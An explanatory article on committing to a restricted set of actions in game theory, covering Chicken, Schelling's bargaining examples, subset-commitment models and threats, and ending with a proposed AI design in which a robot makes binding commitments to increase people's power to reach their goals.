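# Committing publicly to a restricted set of actions

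## What it means to commit to a restricted set of actions

In game theory, the study of decisions whose results depend on what several parties do, a party makes a commitment when it visibly and irrevocably rules out some of its own possible actions before another party acts. For example, a firm might build a plant too small to flood the market, or a government might write a ceiling on its tax rate into the constitution. The party that commits is called the leader, and the party that sees the commitment and then acts is called the follower. The leader gives up some of its options hoping to change how the follower acts.

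### Games, best replies and equilibria

*Commitment and Extortion* (Harrenstein, Brandt and Fischer, 2007) defines a game by its players, the actions available to each, and a rule that gives each player a number, called a payoff, for every combination of the players' actions. The payoff measures how much the player wants that outcome, for whatever reason, so it need not be money. A player's action set consists of the actions the player can still take at a given point.

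A player's best reply is the action that gives the player the highest payoff, given what it expects the others to do. A Nash equilibrium is a prediction for the whole game in which everyone plays a best reply to everyone else. Myerson (2009), in *Learning from Schelling's Strategy of Conflict*, gives the basic reason for taking such predictions seriously. If all the players believed some other prediction, at least one of them would have a reason to depart from it. But many games have more than one Nash equilibrium, and this argument doesn't settle which one to expect.

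Chicken is a game of that kind. Two drivers head towards each other, and each can swerve or go straight. In the table, driver 1's payoff comes first in each cell.

| | Driver 2 swerves | Driver 2 goes straight |
|---|---|---|
| **Driver 1 swerves** | 0, 0 | −1, 1 |
| **Driver 1 goes straight** | 1, −1 | −5, −5 |

The numbers come from Slantchev's *National Security Strategy* (2014), which uses them to model a crisis between two states that can each escalate or back down. Each driver does best to go straight if the other swerves, and to swerve if the other goes straight. That gives two equilibria in which one driver goes straight and the other swerves. In a third, each driver goes straight with probability one fifth, so they crash 4% of the time, and each has an expected payoff of −0.2. Slantchev considers this third equilibrium the reasonable prediction for a real crisis, in which neither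 side knows who will give way.

Now suppose driver 1 pulls out her steering wheel and throws it out the window where driver 2 can see it, as in the textbook chapter *Strategic moves and commitment*. Her action set shrinks to "go straight", which removes the top row of the table. Driver 2 gets −5 if he goes straight and −1 if he swerves, so he swerves and driver 1 gets 1.

The wheel has also turned a one-stage game into a two-stage game. The standard way to solve a two-stage game is to work out what the last player would do in each possible situation, then choose the earlier player's best move given those responses. Game theorists call such a solution subgame perfect. It rules out plans that depend on someone later doing something they would not then want to do. *Strategic moves and commitment* gives the example of a customer who threatens to complain about bad service. After bad service,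 the customer gets −1 from complaining and 1 from keeping quiet. The company can work out that the customer will keep quiet, and it earns 2 from bad service and 1 from good service, so it ignores the threat and provides bad service.

### Why losing an option can help

A lone decision-maker with stable preferences never gains from losing an option. The best action in a restricted set is also available in the full set, so the best action in the full set is at least as good.

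The argument fails in a game because it holds everything else fixed. Driver 1's payoff depends on her own action and on driver 2's, and driver 2's action depends on what he thinks she can do. If he had been bound to go straight whatever happened, throwing away the wheel would have lowered her payoff by 4 units, from −1 to −5. No entry in the table improved for driver 1, so throwing away the wheel helps her only because he responds to it. A player can gain when some of the player's possible outcomes get worse and none gets better. Schelling (1960), in *The Strategy of Conflict*, thought that perhaps no other single principle of game theory captured so well what is special about games that mix conflict with common interest.

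People who limit their own choices when they have no opponent are still in a situation rather like a game between two parties, because they don't trust their later selves. Schelling mentions the dieter who bets that he will keep to his diet, and the smoker who takes a holiday deep in the wilds without cigarettes.

A leader can even benefit from committing to an action that looks foolish by itself. In a game that Harrenstein and colleagues describe, one action gives the leader a payoff one unit lower than the alternative, whatever the follower does. Committing to that action still raises the leader's payoff from 1 to 2, because the follower then prefers a different reply.

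Losing an option does not always help. If driver 1 jams her wheel so that the car can only swerve, driver 2 goes straight and driver 1 gets −1, which is worse than the −0.2 she could expect before. And where one side's gain is always the other's loss, as in two-player poker, a player who reveals a fixed action only helps the opponent. Commitment can be useful in Chicken because both drivers want to avoid the crash. In *Leadership games with convex strategy sets*, von Stengel and Zamir (2010) prove that a leader who can commit to any strategy, including random mixtures of actions, does at least as well in equilibrium as when both players act at once. This result assumes that the leader commits to the right strategy, which requires knowing how the follower will reply.

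### One action or a smaller set

Committing to a restricted set of actions means ruling out some of one's actions and keeping the rest. Committing to a single action is the extreme case, as when a driver in the game of chicken throws away the steering wheel. Most restrictions outside textbooks are looser. A plant that can make at most 1,000 units a week can also make 600, and a government that has promised not to raise taxes above 30% can still choose any rate up to 30%.

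Schelling (1956), in *An Essay on Bargaining*, describes a buyer who values a house at $20,000 but would like to pay $16,000. The buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third party to pay no more than $16,000 or forfeit $5,000. Any higher price would now cost the buyer a total of more than $21,000, so the buyer would rather walk away. The buyer can still pay any price up to $16,000. A seller willing to sell at $16,000 can only accept that price or lose the sale. Schelling gets the same result with an agent whose board has authorised $16,000 and cannot meet again for months.

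A restricted set can also leave out a middle option. Schelling considers a member of parliament who might give in to pressure and accept a second-best proposal. If an early vote eliminates that proposal, only the member's first and third choices remain. Everyone knows how strongly the member prefers the first to the third, so nobody bothers to make a threat.

The follower knows what the leader will do if the leader has committed to a single action, but has to predict the leader's choice if several actions remain. This is easy in Schelling's examples, because the leader has an obvious choice among the remaining actions. A government with a 30% ceiling is much harder to predict. Game theorists have since built formal models in which players first restrict themselves to subsets of their actions and then choose within them.

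### Unconditional commitments, threats and promises

The restrictions described so far apply whatever the follower does. A conditional commitment instead fixes how the leader will respond to the follower's action, so the actions it removes from the leader's set depend on what the follower does.

Harrenstein and colleagues give a small game that shows why the difference matters. The row player's payoff comes first.

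| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 2, 2 | 0, 0 |
| **Bottom** | 1, 3 | 3, 1 |

Without any commitment, the column player prefers left in both rows, so the row player chooses top and each gets 2. An unconditional commitment doesn't help the column player. Committing to left changes nothing, and committing to right makes the row player choose bottom, which leaves the column player with 1. But if the column player can commit to playing right after top and left after bottom, the row player gets 0 from top and 1 from bottom. The row player therefore chooses bottom, and the column player gets 3.

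This is a threat, and it works only because it is binding. If the row player did play top, the column player would rather play left and get 2 than carry out the threat and get 0. Schelling calls a statement a threat only if the person making it would plainly prefer not to carry it out if the occasion arose. In his terms, someone who tells a trespasser that they will call the police, and would be glad to do so, is only giving a warning.

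Slantchev defines a threat as a pledge to harm the other side if it acts against one's wishes, and a promise as a pledge to benefit it if it complies. The person making the pledge bears a burden when a threat fails, because they then have to carry it out, or when a promise succeeds, because they then have to provide the benefit. Threats and promises often go together. A kidnapper who threatens to harm a hostage must also convincingly promise to release the hostage after receiving the ransom, or the family has little reason to pay.

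### Binding and visible

A restriction changes what the follower does only if it binds the leader and the follower sees it. Schelling requires the commitment to be irrevocable and unambiguously visible to the other side, and Slantchev requires it to be irreversible and observable.

If driver 1 has a spare steering wheel under the seat, and driver 2 knows it, they are back in the original game. A large enough penalty can also make a commitment binding, even if the excluded action remains physically possible, as the house buyer's bet shows. In the Chicken table, swerving saves driver 1 four units when driver 2 goes straight, so a fine of more than 4 for swerving commits her to going straight just as removing the wheel does. With a fine of 3, she would still swerve at the last moment and pay it.

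Visibility matters just as much. Suppose that driver 1 has lost her wheel but driver 2 doesn't know, and he goes straight one time in five as before. Her expected payoff is 0.2 × (−5) + 0.8 × 1, which is −0.2, the same as with the wheel in place. The improvement from −0.2 to 1 comes entirely from his knowing that the wheel is gone. Schelling calls a commitment a needless surrender of flexibility if the other side cannot see and understand it.

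Commitment can also backfire when both sides commit at once. If both drivers throw out their steering wheels at the same moment, each gets −5. Schelling imagines a buyer and a seller who bargain by post and whose offers become final when signed. If each signs before the other's letter arrives, there is no sale, even though both wanted one. People make a restriction binding, and prove that it is, through devices such as contracts, agents and staking their reputation.

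### Where the idea comes from

The leader and follower go back to *Market Structure and Equilibrium* (1934, English translation 2011), the German economist Heinrich von Stackelberg's study of markets with few sellers. In the model now named after him, one firm sets its output first, and a rival sees it and adapts. The economist Eric Maskin credits von Stackelberg with anticipating subgame perfection by many years. Unlike the textbook model, von Stackelberg's original two-firm version had no stable equilibrium, according to *The History of the Static Equilibrium Dominant Firm Price Leadership Model*.

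Thomas Schelling, an American economist, made commitment a subject of its own. In his short 1993 memoir, *Bargaining as Binding Oneself*, he recalls that he thought of the idea in graduate school and then saw it in practice during five years of foreign-aid and military negotiations. His 1956 essay became the second chapter of *The Strategy of Conflict*, and a later chapter adds most of the formal treatment of threats and promises. John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten, who did much to build modern game theory, wrote in 1988 that Schelling had been the first to point out how much depends on whether one can make firm commitments. Myerson quotes the remark and traces their turn to this branch of game theory partly to Schelling's book.

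### Steering or reassuring

In most of the examples so far, the leader knows what the follower wants. Driver 1 counts on driver 2 preferring to lose the game rather than crash. If he would rather die than swerve, they both die, because she has no wheel to steer with. The house buyer counts on the seller being willing to accept $16,000. If the seller's minimum is $17,000, the buyer's bet prevents a sale that would have suited them both.

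Other restrictions seem to require less knowledge. Schelling points out that corporations have a legal right to be sued, which allows them to borrow. A lender who can go to court has less to fear from a borrower who might not pay, and the borrower doesn't need to know what the lender hopes to do with the interest. The ceiling on taxes may work similarly for investors with very different plans, because a rate of 60% would hurt them all.

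One could still describe the loan and the tax ceiling in terms of Chicken, since in each case the follower ends up doing something that suits the leader. The disagreement is about whether a commitment works by steering the follower towards a reply the leader has predicted, or by reassuring the follower, whatever it wants, that certain bad things will not happen. It is therefore also about how much the leader has to know.

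## Committing in order to change the other party's best reply

On the strategic view, a commitment helps the leader when it changes the follower's best reply to one the leader prefers. Economists use exact models of this effect to calculate what a leader gains from a restriction and which actions the leader should keep.

### Restricting first and playing afterwards

*Commitment games* (Renou, 2009) adds a commitment stage before an ordinary game. In that stage, all players simultaneously and publicly rule out as many of their own actions as they like, from none to all but one. They then see which actions the others have kept and choose simultaneously from their own remaining actions. Payoffs depend only on these final choices, so a restriction affects payoffs only if it changes what someone chooses. The solution is again subgame perfect, so players anticipate how the game would be played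 under each combination of restrictions before deciding what to rule out.

Ishii (2022), in *Commitment games revisited*, illustrates the model with a small game. Player 1 chooses the row, and her payoff comes first.

| | a | b |
|---|---|---|
| **a** | 2, 2 | 0, 0 |
| **b** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

Player 1 does better with b whatever player 2 does. Player 2 can work this out, so he plays b too, and each gets 1. But if player 1 rules out b in the first stage, player 2 gets 2 from a and 0 from b, so he chooses a and both get 2. In the second stage player 1 would prefer to play b, which would give her 3, so she gains from ruling it out only because player 2 knows that she can't play it.

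### Why keep more than one action

If only one player can commit, she never needs to keep more than one action (leaving aside random mixtures and ties). Whatever set she keeps, she ends up choosing one action from it, and the follower plays a best reply to that action. She could have committed to that action alone and got the same reply.

When the other player can also commit, the actions a player keeps determine how she will respond to his commitment, so an action she doesn't expect to use can still deter him. *Coordinating by Not Committing* (Dutta and Ishii, 2013) describes a trade-off between restricting one's actions to make certain choices credible and staying flexible enough to deter the opponent.

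Bade, Haeringer and Renou (2006), in *Bilateral Commitment*, give a numerical example. Two players each pick a number from 0 to 2. If player 1 picks x and player 2 picks y, their payoffs are:

- Player 1: x / (x/4 + y) − x
- Player 2: −(y + x/2 − 2/3)² − 20x

Player 1 chooses x and wants y to be low. Player 2 chooses y and wants x to be low, since each unit of x lowers his payoff by 20. He cares much less about keeping y close to 2/3 − x/2, but he controls only y, so this is his best reply to x as long as x is at most 4/3. Player 1's best reply to y is 4√y − 4y, which rises to 1 when y is 1/4 and then falls to 0 when y is 1.

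| Commitments | x | y | Player 1 gets | Player 2 gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.98 | 0.18 | 1.33 | −19.52 |
| Only player 1 commits, to her best single number | 1.33 | 0 | 2.67 | −26.67 |
| Only player 2 commits, to his best single number | 0 | 1 | 0 | −0.11 |
| Player 1 keeps 8/9 to 1, player 2 commits to 1/9 | 0.89 | 0.11 | 1.78 | −17.79 |

When one player leads alone, the other does worse than with no commitments. The last row is better for both than the first.

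If player 1 committed to 8/9 alone, player 2's best reply would be 2/9, and player 1's payoff would drop to 1.11, less than she gets with no commitments at all. If she also keeps the numbers from 8/9 up to 1 available, she can answer 2/9 by raising x to about 0.997. Player 2 would then be more than 2 units worse off than if he had committed to 1/9, whereas he would gain only about 0.01 by switching to 2/9 if she stayed at 8/9. The threat of this punishment leads him to commit to 1/9, so she never has to use the numbers above 8/9.

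She also needs to give up the low numbers. If she kept them, player 2 would commit to 1, her best reply would be 0, and she would get nothing, as in the third row of the table.

Player 1 would do better still as the only leader, but both players commit at the same time here, so she can't count on leading. All four rows are possible equilibria once both players can commit, and the model doesn't determine which to expect. Bade and colleagues regard this as a merit. They read the set of equilibria as a list of the agreements two parties could reach when nobody can enforce them.

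### Which outcomes commitments can sustain

Bade and colleagues prove general results for two-player games in which each player chooses from an interval of numbers and can restrict themselves only to a smaller interval. (Some leaders have less freedom, such as a partner who can add to a contribution but never withdraw it.) Each player's payoff is continuous and, for any given action of the other player, rises up to a single best action and falls after it (strict quasi-concavity). Many economic models of prices, outputs and taxes fit these assumptions, but games with a short list of separate actions don't, even if the players can randomise.

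One useful consequence is that a player whose best reply is off limits will play the permitted action nearest to it.

The players can sustain every Nash equilibrium of the original game by each committing to their own equilibrium action. Each is then playing a best reply to an action the other cannot change, so neither gains from a different restriction. The players can also sustain both leader-follower outcomes, in which the leader commits to one action and the follower keeps all of theirs available.

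For any other pair of actions, at least one player must be playing their unrestricted best reply. Suppose neither is. Then each player is at an endpoint of their own interval and would prefer an action outside it. Player 2 could have committed to an action slightly closer to his best reply. Player 1 would still be at her endpoint, so she wouldn't change her action, and he would gain. The original pair of restrictions was therefore not an equilibrium.

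This leads to a short test for whether commitments can sustain a given pair of actions. If one player is playing a best reply, the other may as well commit to a single action. The first player then only needs to rule out actions on one side of the best reply, either everything below it or everything above it. Either player can be the one who commits to a single action, and the other can rule out either side, which gives four "simple commitments". If none of the four sustains the pair, no other restrictions do, although there are infinitely many.

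Of the four simple commitments for the pair (8/9, 1/9) from the example, only one works. In two of them, player 1 commits to 8/9 alone, and both fail because player 2 would reply with 2/9. In the third, player 2 commits to 1/9 and player 1 keeps everything up to 8/9, which fails because player 2 would rather commit to 1. In the fourth, which works, player 1 keeps 8/9 and everything above it. Whether she stops at 1 makes no difference, because her best reply is never above 1.

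The set of sustainable outcomes is smaller if players must either commit to a single action or stay completely flexible. According to Bade and colleagues, only the original Nash equilibria and some of the leader-follower outcomes then remain. *Commitment Robust Equilibria and Endogenous Timing* (van Damme and Hurkens, 1993) studies a version of this choice in which each player can move early, which forces the other to reply, or late, which allows a reply to the other's move. Every equilibrium without randomisation remains possible, but most equilibria with randomisation do not.

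In the interval games, subset commitments almost always lead to inefficient outcomes, meaning that some other pair of actions would be better for both players. If each player's payoff always moves in one direction as the other's action rises, and so does each player's best reply, subset commitments can make both players better off than they were in equilibrium only if having one of them lead would already do so. This limit does not apply to the numerical example, because player 1's best reply first rises and then falls. A mutual gain that requires keeping several actions is therefore possible in these games, but it depends on a rather special feature of this kind.

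Bade and colleagues apply the model to tax treaties. Two countries compete for mobile capital, and each sets its tax lower than it would like for fear of losing capital to the other. A treaty limits each country to a range of rates, which the country then writes into national law. Every outcome that such a treaty can sustain, other than the original equilibrium, is better for both countries than having no treaty. But none is efficient, and each is worse for both countries than some outcome in which one country sets its rate first.

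### Games with only a few actions

The journal version, also titled *Bilateral commitment* (Bade, Haeringer and Renou, 2009), lets players restrict themselves gradually over several rounds. In the interval games, this doesn't change which outcomes they can sustain, but it can matter a lot when players have only a few actions. Here are three of the five actions each player has in a game from Ishii.

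| | c | d | e |
|---|---|---|---|
| **c** | 3, 4 | 0, 5 | −1, 5 |
| **d** | 0, 1 | 2, 2 | 0, 0 |
| **e** | 4, 0 | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

Without commitments, both players choose e and get 1. Both would prefer to play c, but player 2 could then get 5 instead of 4 by switching to d or e, so he has to give up both. He also needs e, however, to punish player 1 if she keeps e. Once he has given it up, she can keep e and get 4 instead of 3. With one round of commitments, the best they can sustain without randomising is for both to play d and get 2.

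A second round solves this problem. Player 1 gives up e first, while player 2 still has all his actions. Player 2 can then safely give up d and e, and the players get 3 and 4. In the full game, the players can reach an outcome worth 9 and 10 in four rounds. Ishii also constructs a game in which a single round has no equilibrium unless the players choose their restrictions at random.

Dutta and Ishii suppose that each restriction slightly lowers the payoff of the player who makes it, and that players can also commit not to make any further commitments. They find that in pure coordination games, where both players want to match each other and agree on which match is best, the only possible outcome is the best one. Under Renou's rules, the players could get stuck by each committing to the same inferior action. Under Dutta and Ishii's, this pair of commitments is no longer stable, because once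 one player has committed, the other can match that action without committing and so avoid the loss. Being able to commit is enough to produce the best outcome, even if neither player does.

Commitment can also help in the prisoner's dilemma. Each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if they both cooperate than if both defect. If the players know how many times they will repeat the game, reasoning backwards from the last round leads them to defect in every round. *Unilateral commitment in the finitely repeated prisoners' dilemma* (1998) adds an opening round in which players can publicly commit to a subset of their strategies for the whole series. Renou shows that being able to commit can lead to efficient outcomes in such games.

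### Threats and promises

A player who keeps extra actions as a punishment still has to want to use them when the time comes, as in the numerical example, where raising x to 0.997 is player 1's best reply. A binding conditional commitment removes this requirement.

Harrenstein and colleagues give a procedure for finding the leader's best conditional commitment in a two-player game:

1. Take the outcome that the leader likes best, and promise the leader's part in it.
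2. For each of the follower's other actions, threaten the response that gives the follower the lowest payoff.
3. If the follower can't do better by choosing one of those other actions, stop.
4. Otherwise, take the leader's next best outcome and try again.

In the top-bottom, left-right game described earlier, the procedure stops at the first attempt, because the column player's threat to answer top with right already secures his favourite outcome, with a payoff of 3.

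In the same game, the column player can also commit to a random mixture that plays left three quarters of the time. The row player then expects 1.5 from either row, and if she breaks the tie by choosing bottom, he expects 2.5. This is more than the 2 he gets without commitments but less than the 3 he gets from the threat. Harrenstein and colleagues also describe a three-player game in which one player can get at most 1 from conditional commitments but 2 from a random mixture, so neither kind of commitment is better in every game.

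Conditional commitments also avoid the inefficiency that Bade and colleagues found. If some outcome is better for everyone than the one the threats secure, the players can promise the better outcome and keep the same threats, and nobody has a new reason to defy them. Harrenstein and colleagues use this argument to prove that every game has an efficient solution of this kind.

*A Commitment Folk Theorem* (Kalai, Kalai and colleagues, 2010) shows that when both players in a two-player game can make commitments that depend on each other's, they can sustain any feasible pair of payoffs that gives each player at least what that player could secure alone.

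Whether it helps to commit first depends on the kind of commitment. In rock-paper-scissors, a player who commits first to a single move loses, but a player who commits first to a response for each move can promise to play whatever beats the opponent's move. Harrenstein and colleagues prove that in two-player games with conditional commitments, going first is never worse than going second.

This doesn't hold with three players. In one example, two allies have identical payoffs and face an opponent whose interests partly differ from theirs. If the ally in the weaker position commits first, the opponent can force an outcome where the opponent gets 2 and each ally gets 1. If the stronger ally commits first and the weaker one last, the stronger ally can threaten the opponent, and each ally gets 2.

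### Games that commitments cannot change

In *Which Games are Unaffected by Absolute Commitments?*, Landis and Schwartzbach (2023) consider commitments that are irrevocable and can depend on the commitments of others. They have in mind programs that run automatically on a blockchain. They call a game Stackelberg resilient if letting the players make such commitments, in any order, does not change the equilibrium payoffs.

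The ability to commit can enable extortion. In one example game, a player with a coin chooses whether to give it to a second player, who then chooses whether to start a nuclear war that would destroy them both. If she can't commit in advance, he keeps the coin, because he knows she wouldn't carry out a threat of war. If she can commit to starting the war unless she gets the coin, he hands it over.

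Such a threat is worth making only if the leader has a punishment available and some outcome is better for the leader than the existing one. A game is therefore resilient if everyone has the same favourite outcome and it is already the equilibrium. Landis and Schwartzbach show that testing for resilience is computationally intractable in general, although an efficient method exists for two-player games in which both players see all earlier moves.

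The paper compares two escrow schemes, which hold a buyer's payment until the goods arrive. In one scheme, the buyer and seller each pay a deposit, and the buyer loses theirs for falsely claiming that the goods were wrong. If the goods are worth 100 to the buyer, the price is 60 and the deposit is 20, an honest purchase leaves the buyer 40 ahead. But the seller can commit to sending the wrong goods unless the buyer commits to making a false complaint. Complying leaves the buyer 20 ahead after losing the deposit, while refusing leaves the buyer with 0, so the buyer complies.

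The seller earns the same either way, so this attack requires a seller willing to harm the buyer for no profit. The other scheme is resilient. An outside judge who sometimes makes mistakes settles disputes, so a false complaint might cost the seller money.

Letting more players commit can make a resilient game vulnerable, but taking that power away from some of them never does. Landis and Schwartzbach describe a three-player game that no single player's commitment can change. When two players can commit, however, the first can get a better outcome by threatening the second.

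### Where the leader needs the follower's payoffs

A leader who commits to a single action chooses the one that gives the leader the highest payoff after the follower has replied. The leader can rank the possible outcomes using only the leader's own payoffs, but predicting which outcome each commitment will produce also requires the follower's best replies, which depend on the follower's payoffs. Bade and colleagues' test also requires the other player's best replies, because it checks what one player would gain from each possible commitment given those replies.

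The knowledge doesn't have to be complete. In Ishii's first game, player 1 needs to know only that player 2 would rather play a than b once she is bound to a, not by how much. To keep a punishment in reserve, the leader has to know that it would hurt the other party enough to deter them. If player 2 in the numerical example didn't mind high values of x, so that the 20 in his payoff was really 0, player 1's reserve of numbers up to 1 would not deter him. He would commit to 0.18, as in the original equilibrium, and her payoff would return to 1.33.

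In Harrenstein and colleagues' procedure, the leader can take the first step without knowing anything about the follower. For the second step, the leader must know which response the follower would like least, and for the third, whether the follower would rather comply than suffer that response. Landis and Schwartzbach's method for finding threats makes the same comparison.

A mistake at the third step can leave the leader worse off than with no commitment. Suppose the column player thinks the row player would get 0 from top and right, but she would actually get 2. She then prefers top despite the threat. He is bound to play right and gets 0, whereas he would have got 2 without the threat.

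## Committing in order to remove the other party's worst cases

On the assurance view, a leader can gain from a commitment without knowing what the follower wants, because the commitment leaves the follower fewer bad possibilities to guard against.

*Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025), by Jobst Heitzig of the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research and independent researcher Ram Potham, models this idea formally. The paper proposes that AI systems should aim to increase people's power to reach their goals. In the model, this aim gives a robot a reason to make commitments to people whose goals it doesn't know.

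### A robot that does not know anyone's goal

The model has a robot and one or more humans. A goal is a set of states of the world, any of which would satisfy the human, such as all the states in which they are home by six. The robot has a list of goals that the human might have, but it doesn't try to guess which one they actually have. Some other proposals have an AI system learn people's preferences by watching them. Heitzig and Potham avoid this because people's goals change and because the same behaviour can fit many goals.

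The robot's reward depends on the human's power. For each goal on the list, the robot estimates the probability V that the human would reach it if they tried. It then calculates:

power = log₂ (the sum of V^ζ over all goals)

The exponent ζ (zeta) is greater than 1, which favours reliability, and Heitzig and Potham suggest 2. With ζ = 2, the sum for a human who can choose between two certain outcomes is 1² + 1² = 2, which is 1 bit of power. If they can only choose between two coin tosses, they can reach each of four outcomes half the time, so the sum is 4 × (1/2)² = 1, which is 0 bits. Someone who can reach any of k goals for certain has log₂ k bits, so doubling the number of goals adds one bit.

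When there are several humans, the robot gives extra weight to those with little power. If one person's power falls from 1 bit to 0, no gain to someone who already has at least 1 bit can make up for it.

Heitzig and Potham tested the approach in a small grid world where a locked door blocked the human's path. In all five training runs, the robot learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and move out of the way without knowing which square the human wanted to reach. This is some evidence that a robot can help people without guessing their goals, but the task did not involve commitments.

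An older measure, empowerment, counts how much a person's actions can affect the world, whether or not the effects matter to anyone. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) shows how far the two measures can diverge. In one example, a human has four possible goals and three moves. One robot blocks all four goals but lets the human flip seven switches unrelated to them, which gives 9 bits of empowerment. Another robot freezes the switches and lets the human reach any of the goals, which is clearly more useful but gives only about 3.7 bits. The paper does not claim that maximising either measure would be safe by itself.

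### Planning for the robot's worst remaining action

To estimate how likely the human is to reach each goal, the robot has to predict what the human will do. It assumes that the human values each of their own actions according to the following equation, given here in slightly simpler notation than in the paper:

Q(s, g, a) = E_b [ min_{r ∈ A(s)} E_{s′} [ U(s′, g) + γ V(s′, g) ] ]

- Q(s, g, a) is the value of action a to a human who is in state s and has goal g.
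- E_b is an average over b, the actions that other humans might take, weighted by how likely this human thinks they are.
- A(s) is the robot's action set in state s, which contains only the actions it has not ruled out. The minimum selects the action r in this set that is worst for goal g.
- E_{s′} is an average over the possible next states s′, since actions can have uncertain results.
- U(s′, g) is 1 if the next state satisfies the goal and 0 if it doesn't.
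- V(s′, g) is the human's own estimate of the value of carrying on from the next state. The discount factor γ is below 1, so later success counts for less.

The human plans as if the robot will see what everyone does and then take whichever remaining action is worst for the human's goal. But the robot cannot control chance, because the minimum applies to the average over next states.

The human usually picks a better action over a worse one. The probability of choosing an action is proportional to e^(βQ), where the rationality parameter β measures how reliable the human is. When β is zero, they choose at random, and when it is infinite, they always choose the best action. In the model, the human can also act from habit some of the time.

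In the model, the state includes a record of the robot's commitments. If two rooms are identical except that in one of them the robot has promised not to lock the door, they count as different states, with different sets of robot actions. Making a promise is an ordinary action that leads to a state with a smaller action set. The model assumes that the promise is binding and that the human knows about it.

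The robot uses the minimum only to predict the human's choices. The V in the power formula is the effective goal attainment, the probability that the human reaches the goal given what the robot actually plans to do. The minimum therefore affects the robot's reward only by affecting how the human acts.

### Why a smaller set cannot lower the minimum

Let A be the robot's action set, and let A′ be a smaller set of actions from A. For any goal, let m be the human's lowest chance of reaching it over all the actions in A. Every action in A′ is also in A, so the human's lowest chance over A′ is at least m.

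The proof uses no information about the goal, so it applies to every goal and to every person the robot deals with. Averaging over what other people might do doesn't change the conclusion.

In this made-up example, a person in an office has one of three goals, and the table gives their chance of reaching it after each of the robot's actions.

| Robot's action | Finish a report | Catch a train | Take a nap |
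|---|---|---|---|
| Stand still | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| Tidy the office | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Lock the door | 0.9 | 0 | 0.9 |

The worst cases depend on which actions the robot has left:

| Robot's remaining actions | Finish a report | Catch a train | Take a nap |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 0.3 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Stand still or tidy | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Stand still or lock | 0.8 | 0 | 0.9 |
| Stand still | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.9 |

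Removing an action never lowers any of these numbers, so the robot can promise not to lock the door without knowing whether the person has a train to catch. Knowing something about people's likely goals still helps it decide what to promise, because a promise not to tidy the office does nothing for someone whose only worry is getting locked in.

On the assurance view too, a commitment increases the robot's reward only by changing what the person does. If a promise improved the person's worst case by raising the value of all their actions by the same amount, they would make the same choices as before, and the robot's reward wouldn't increase.

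Heitzig and Potham give an example in which a robot and a human drive towards each other on a street. If the robot hasn't committed to a side, the human has to allow for a crash whichever side they choose. Both sides look equally bad, so the human picks one at random. If the robot commits to driving on the right, the human will probably do the same.

As an invented example, suppose that the human might be going to any of four places, and that a crash would stop them from getting there. If the robot makes no commitment, they have a 50% chance of reaching each place, so their power is log₂(4 × 0.5²) = 0 bits. If it commits and β is 5, they choose the safe side 99.3% of the time, which raises their power to almost 2 bits, and the robot doesn't need to know where they are going. Committing to the left would work just as well, unless the human is in the habit of driving on the right.

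Throwing away the steering wheel in Chicken gives no such reassurance. Driver 2's worst case is −1 if he swerves and −5 if he goes straight, both before and after driver 1 loses her wheel. If he planned for the worst, he would have swerved anyway. If driver 1 instead jammed her wheel so that the car could only swerve, his worst cases would improve to 0 and 1, but she would lose. So a commitment can reassure the follower but leave the leader worse off. This conflict doesn't arise for the robot because its reward is the human's power.

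### Rules that bind everyone

Separate research on groups of robots also supports the assurance view. A social law, like a traffic rule, limits what each agent may do so that agents with different goals don't get in each other's way.

*Social Laws for Multi-agent Coordination in Stochastic Environments* (Fernandez, Probine and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with two agents in opposite corners of a two-by-two grid. Each gets a reward of 1 for reaching the other's starting square, but if they land on the same square they crash and get nothing. Without a law, neither agent can guarantee itself more than 0, because it cannot rule out a crash. If a law allows only clockwise moves, the agents stay in opposite corners and swap places after two moves, so each gets 1.

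This law would also suit agents with other destinations, since moving clockwise takes an agent through every square. Only one agent would need to commit publicly to moving clockwise, because the other could then safely do the same.

Fernandez and colleagues' general definition of a guarantee is weaker than a true worst-case guarantee. They first calculate what an agent could earn if the others followed some default behaviour, such as standing still. They then calculate what fraction of this amount the agent keeps when everyone obeys the law and follows the plan that would be best under that assumption. An agent that obeyed the law but moved unpredictably could reduce another agent's earnings by more than the guarantee allows for.

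Strict laws can also do more harm than good. Fernandez and colleagues give the example of a speed limit of 10 miles per hour for self-driving cars. The cars would rarely interfere with each other, but none of them could get far. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a car's best possible outcome under the strict law is worth 30 and the car is guaranteed 95% of that, or 28.5. If a looser law raises the best possible outcome to 80 and guarantees only 70% of it, the car is still guaranteed 56.

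This doesn't contradict the proof about smaller sets, which covers only restrictions on the other party. A speed limit also restricts the car whose guarantee we are assessing. It removes some of the dangers from other cars, but also some of that car's own best options.

### A deliberately pessimistic model

Heitzig and Potham's robot assumes that people plan for the worst action it could take. People who have worked with a helpful robot for months probably don't plan this way, but Heitzig and Potham say they chose the assumption for the incentive it creates, not for realism. Under this assumption, the robot predicts that people will act more effectively once it has ruled out harmful actions, so it has a reason to make commitments.

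This choice can lead the robot to overvalue promises, because it uses the pessimistic model to predict what people will do, and its estimate of their effective goal attainment depends on those predictions. If someone already trusts the robot not to lock the door, a promise will change their behaviour less than the robot expects. The robot may then put effort into unnecessary promises, or give up useful actions for too little benefit.

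*A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (Heitzig and Potham, 2026) drops the minimum from its main equations. It takes the model of human behaviour as given, so designers can supply whatever model they think best. The robot still doesn't know or guess the human's goal, and the state still records which actions the robot has committed to choose from.

The power formula is the same, but the 2026 paper derives it from a set of axioms. Under one axiom, adding a goal the human has no chance of reaching doesn't change their power. Under another, shifting some chance of success from a less attainable goal to a more attainable one increases their power, which is why ζ has to be greater than 1. The paper also requires every state to satisfy at least one goal on the list, so unlike in the 2025 version, a person's power can't be negative.

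In the new paper's main result on commitments, the human is perfectly rational and thinks the robot might take any action it hasn't ruled out. A commitment helps by making the human's beliefs about the robot more accurate. The robot still doesn't need to know the human's goal. But some restrictions can now lower the human's estimate for some goals, because the estimate is an average, which can fall when a good action is removed.

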